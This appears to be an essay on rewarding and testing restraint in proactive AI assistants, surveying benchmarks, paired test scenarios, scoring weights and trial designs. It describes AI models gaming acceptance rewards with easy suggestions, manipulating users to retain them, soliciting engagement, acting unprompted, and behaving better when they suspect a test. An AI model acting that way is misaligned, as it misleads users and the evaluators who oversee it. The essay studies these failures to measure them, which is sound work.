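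An assistant rewarded for acceptance can raise its reward without changing what people want, by offering things that are easy to accept, such as a reminder to drink some water, or by phrasing its offers so that refusing feels rude. In the reward example, a suggestion that nobody needed but 90 per cent of people accepted would score 0.68 after the penalty for spoilt time. Hindsight ratings should catch some of this, because few people will still be grateful for the reminder by Sunday.

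The last failure, which is the most tempting for a developer who has read the research on leisure, is to reward the assistant for each undisturbed hour of the user's free time. The assistant would then have a reason to discourage the user from joining a choir, since rehearsals take up Tuesday evenings. It might also count an afternoon of worrying on the sofa as a success. The reward would turn leisure into another goal, one the user never stated, and if the assistant reported the total hours, the user would have a new number to keep up.

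Treating restraint as a limit is safer than treating it as something to maximise. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a framework in which the assistant may always stay silent, interruptions have a budget, and no expected benefit, however large, can make up for a missing permission. An assistant allowed one unrequested message per weekend gains nothing by producing more leisure. It only has to choose the message well or not send one.

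### Who gains from silence?

The company that trains the assistant also chooses the reward, and it has an interest in the assistant talking. Its figures include accepted suggestions, which may bring a commission, but not undisturbed walks. In the reward example, speaking was worth −0.10 after the penalty for spoilt time. If the company added 0.5 for each accepted suggestion because it took a share of the sale, speaking would be worth 0.025, and the model would go back to talking at every opportunity.

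Companies have some reasons to hold back. Running a proactive assistant uses a lot of computing power, which is expensive when users pay a flat subscription. A shop has a reason to let its software leave a customer alone for a while, because the customer may buy more later. People also switch off assistants that annoy them. But that encourages a company to keep its assistant just short of annoying enough to switch off, and a user can still lose many pleasant afternoons to such an assistant.

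A company could reduce the conflict by keeping sales out of the reward and letting each user set the penalty for an interruption, as LookOut's users could in 1999. It could also publish the default penalty. If the default were zero, users would know why their assistant interrupted them so often.

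## How could restraint be tested?

A company could publish its penalty for interruptions and still sell an assistant that interrupts constantly, because training doesn't always produce the behaviour the developer wanted. Somebody has to check what the assistant does. Researchers have built many tests of how AI models treat their users, including several for proactive assistants. There seems to be no published test of whether an assistant leaves people's leisure alone when nothing is wrong, and an assistant that did so would score lower on some existing tests.

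### Attention and agency

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, includes respect for users' attention among its eight principles. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, describes how its makers tested 15 models on 800 scenarios with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them. All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, but more than two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard the principles.

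Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports that nearly all of the 14 models tested struggled to respect users' attention, even without hostile instructions. According to ForkLog, the models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours-long exchanges instead of suggesting a break. That is a fair criticism, but it concerns people who are already talking to a chatbot, so it can't show whether an assistant would leave them alone on a walk. The test might also reward Claude's habit of telling people to go to bed, if suggesting a break improves the score.

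*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulation, and used AI judges to mark the replies. One kind, "user retention", means posing as the user's friend. It appeared in 77 per cent of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. All the models are now old. The test doesn't cover nagging, which Kran and colleagues point out could appear in assistants that send push notifications.

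ImpactBench is much newer and larger. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that in emotional conversations the models avoided soliciting further engagement 1.7 per cent of the time. These were stress tests in which the simulated user pushed the model towards failure, so the figure doesn't show how often models solicit engagement in ordinary use.

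*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests for each. One behaviour, "avoid value manipulation", comes closer to the problem of goal-free time. In these requests, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money. Someone who walks to work along the canal because they like it is in a similar position. The average score on this behaviour was 42.1 per cent, and Anthropic's models, which did best across all six, averaged only 25.1 per cent. However, models may be more willing to defend a user's liking for a canal walk than a liking for palindromes, and these simulated users had all asked for help.

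Such tests also become outdated quickly. Under "maintain social boundaries", Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points when a model claims an ability it lacks, such as checking in with the user proactively, which OpenAI's dots can now do.

### When growth earns the points

Some tests reward an assistant for improving its user. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of 100. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith, but has no separate category for leisure. A pleasant afternoon could count towards happiness, but the benchmark's definition of character includes "being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later".

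AI judges mark each free-text answer on every dimension they consider relevant. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low mark in one dimension lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose a user mentions that they plan to spend Saturday playing old songs on the guitar. An assistant that recommended a training run first might get marks for character and health that an assistant replying "Have fun" would not.

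HumanAgencyBench rewards models for encouraging learning only when the simulated user has asked for guidance without the answer. This restriction is fair, because a model that encouraged learning in every case would annoy someone who just wanted help with a crossword clue.

*ProactBench* (2026) conflicts with restraint. An assistant passes by addressing a need the user has not signalled, and fails if it is purely reactive. If a user asks for the words to a song they used to sing with their flatmates, an assistant that only supplies the words could fail, while one that offers to organise a reunion could pass. This is a sensible way to measure initiative, but a developer who used the score as a training target would train restraint out of the assistant.

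### Counting unwanted help

Other benchmarks do count false alarms. *PRISM* reports that 22.9 per cent of its system's suggestions were unwanted, compared with 50.2 per cent for one of the models Lu and colleagues trained. The system achieved this with almost no loss of wanted help.

These percentages are shares of the suggestions an assistant makes, so they don't show how often it interrupts. An assistant that makes ten suggestions a day with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate bothers its user twice a day. One that makes a single suggestion a day with a 50 per cent rate does so every other day. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that anyone making claims about a proactive system also report how often it chose to stay silent.

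*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, makes it possible to test restraint. It has 400 scenarios built around 50 invented people with emails, calendars, chats and files. Ten models read events as they unfolded and could do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty people judged 8,000 of the responses. They accepted 72.9 per cent of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8 per cent of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2 per cent came too early or went too far.

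The two best models also held back most, in about 30 per cent of their responses. Qwen3.8-27B held back in only 0.4 per cent. It never failed to act when it should have, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only missed opportunities, but the judges accepted just 55 per cent of what it did.

HALO includes sports and hobbies, where the models held back less often than in any of the other nine domains (7.6 per cent of responses) and sent alerts most often (80.3 per cent). This doesn't prove that models are especially pushy about hobbies, since the scenarios may have called for more alerts. Every HALO scenario also contains a missing prerequisite, a blockage, a risk or an opportunity, so silence is right only when the moment for helping hasn't come or has passed, never because someone is simply playing the guitar and needs no help.

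Two other benchmarks do include cases where the user needs no help. In one case from *KnowU-Bench* (2026), an agent opened a shopping app and began shopping although nothing called for it. *KnowU-Bench* also counts missed help and acting after the user has refused as separate failures, which any test of restraint should copy. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses records of real computer use, describes a person with several browser tabs open. A model correctly predicted that the person needed no help when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it went from the possibility that so many tabs meant information overload to the conclusion that they did. The same reasoning could lead a model to treat almost any idle browsing as a problem.

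### A million and a half conversations

Tests with simulated users can't measure how an assistant affects real ones. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that ought to express their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

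The study could detect people letting Claude run their day, as when one group of users asked it things like whether to shower or eat first. It could also detect regret, such as when people sent messages Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

The study had little chance of detecting free time that an assistant had spoilt. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who cut a walk short or regretted an afternoon without telling Claude. They also studied a chatbot that people had chosen to open. Even if the data had included a reminder to go running, the classifiers would probably have rated it harmless, since their guidelines put help with low-stakes tasks in the lowest category.

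Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Immediate approval is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has respected someone's control over their own life.

### Changing one fact

A better test could use pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one fact that should change the assistant's behaviour. ImpactBench already pairs teenage and adult versions of each situation. To test restraint, the scenarios could differ in whether the user has a goal, what that goal covers, whether the user has made a request, or whether there is a sign of harm.

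Suppose the user is strolling by a canal on a dry Saturday with an empty calendar.

| What the assistant knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Stay silent |
| The user wants to run a half-marathon this year | Stay silent |
| The user wants to run it, and asked to hear about it only on weekdays | Stay silent |
| The user wants to run it, and asked for a reminder every dry Saturday | Send the reminder |
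| Floodwater has covered the path ahead | Warn the user |

Another pair could test the user with the weekday rule on Saturday and again on Monday, when the assistant may mention a run that is due. The test should also include a user who has just said no, to see whether the assistant tries again. Any unrequested message, including "You've earned this afternoon!", should count as an intrusion.

When the right answer is to speak in one case of a pair and stay silent in the other, the assistant should get a point only if it gets both right. An assistant that always speaks or never speaks would then score nothing on those pairs, and one that decides by coin toss would get a quarter of them on average.

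The flood and requested-reminder scenarios have clear answers. People may disagree about the user who has a goal but never mentioned Saturdays, so several people, preferably users of such assistants, should judge that scenario. If they split evenly, there is no right answer without asking the user. Testers could then give credit to an assistant that had asked about Saturdays when the user set the goal.

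### Three assistants

The results still need a score. Suppose a test contains 100 cases of leisure, where the assistant should stay silent, and 100 cases of real need, where it should speak. Assistant A speaks in 5 of the leisure cases and 40 of the cases of need. Assistant B speaks in 30 of the leisure cases and 90 of the cases of need. Assistant C never speaks. The last column counts each intrusion as three times as bad as a missed chance to help.

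| Assistant | Intrusions | Missed needs | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 67.5% | 75 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 80% | 100 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50% | 100 |

B is the most accurate, but A has the lowest cost. Accuracy treats an intrusion and a missed need as equally bad, which is itself a choice of weight. If an intrusion counts *w* times as much as a missed need, the costs are:

A: 5*w* + 60

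B: 30*w* + 10

C: 100

B is best when the weight *w* is below 2, A when it is between 2 and 8, and C when it is above 8. No experiment can settle the correct weight, because that depends on how much people value being left alone. Whoever runs the test should state the weight before seeing the results and publish the raw counts, so that readers who disagree can redo the comparison with their own weight.

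The mix of cases also matters, because a real weekend has far more moments of leisure than of need. With 900 leisure cases and the same rates of speaking, A would intrude 45 times and B 270 times. At a weight of three, A's total penalty would be 195 and B's 820, while C's would still be 100. C, which never speaks, would win, and that would be absurd if one of the missed needs were a gas leak. Each missed need should therefore have its own weight, with a gas leak counting for vastly more than $300 off a television.

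A hundred cases is also a small sample. An assistant that intruded in 5 of them could have a true intrusion rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

### Can an AI mark the answers?

Software can check whether an assistant sent a message without an AI judge, but deciding whether the message was welcome is harder. The evidence for AI judges is fairly good on other subjects. A majority of outside experts agreed with ImpactBench's judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. In HumanAgencyBench, the judge's scores were closer to the average human score than individual people's scores were. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.58 for the judge and 0.32 for people.

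But those figures also show how much people disagree. An AI that matches the average opinion can still be wrong about a particular user, and leisure varies more from person to person than most things. AI judges may also favour some models over others. In *DarkBench*, a Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges about Gemini models promoting their maker's products. It would be safer to let the facts of each scenario determine the right answer where possible, and to use an AI judge from another company for narrower questions, such as whether a message implies that the user is wasting time.

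A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does with customers. A scenario in which someone strums a guitar and the model then gets a chance to interrupt would be easy to recognise as a test. Testers could place that moment in a long record of an ordinary week. With users' permission, they could also compare the test with real use. If an assistant speaks at 5 per cent of leisure moments in the test and 20 per cent in real use, the test is a poor guide to how it treats users.

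They should test the whole product as well as the model. ImpactBench's makers warn that their scores describe model configurations and not finished products.

### Six months of quieter Saturdays

Scenarios can't show whether people are better off with a quieter assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the behaviours they measured. Proactivity is easy to randomise because it's already a setting.

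A trial could assign volunteers to one of three versions of the same assistant for six months. The first would send only safety warnings and whatever the user had requested. The second could add one unrequested message each weekend. The third would use the company's normal settings. A developer might instead withhold messages from everyone on random Saturdays while training the assistant, which would be cheaper but could miss slow changes. For example, a user who has come to expect a nudge may feel watched even on the quiet Saturdays, or may have started to think of weekends as training time.

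The trial would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups requires about 400 people in each. A difference of 0.1, roughly the fall in loneliness when people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks, requires about 1,600 in each. A trial of that size would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with millions of users. Outside researchers should choose the outcomes in advance and have the right to publish the results, since these might be unfavourable to the company.

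The main outcomes should be how much people enjoyed their free time, what they regretted, and whether they would keep their setting. The researchers should also record the downsides of the assistant's silence, such as abandoned races, missed deadlines and things people wished it had told them. People who switch off their assistant's messages partway through should stay in their original group for the analysis, because dropping them would make the normal settings look better than they were.

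To learn whether people would keep a setting, the researchers could describe all three versions at the end and make everyone choose, with nothing selected in advance. Seeing who leaves the setting unchanged isn't enough, because many people never touch their settings. The researchers could also ask how much each person would have to be paid to use a different version for another month. By then, people who have used the quiet version for six months will know things about it that they couldn't have learned from a survey beforehand.

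### Asking without spoiling the answer

The researchers should ask questions rarely, and never during the activity, because frequent questions could spoil participants' leisure. In a short monthly survey, they could ask whether people had spent their free time the way they wanted to, whether the assistant had said anything it shouldn't have, and whether it had failed to mention anything they needed to know. The researchers shouldn't show participants a score or chart of their answers.

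The researchers can also measure any harm the survey itself does. They would randomly assign half of each group to answer every month and the other half to answer only at the end. If the people who answered every month enjoyed their free time less, the survey was probably part of the reason, and the next trial should ask fewer questions.
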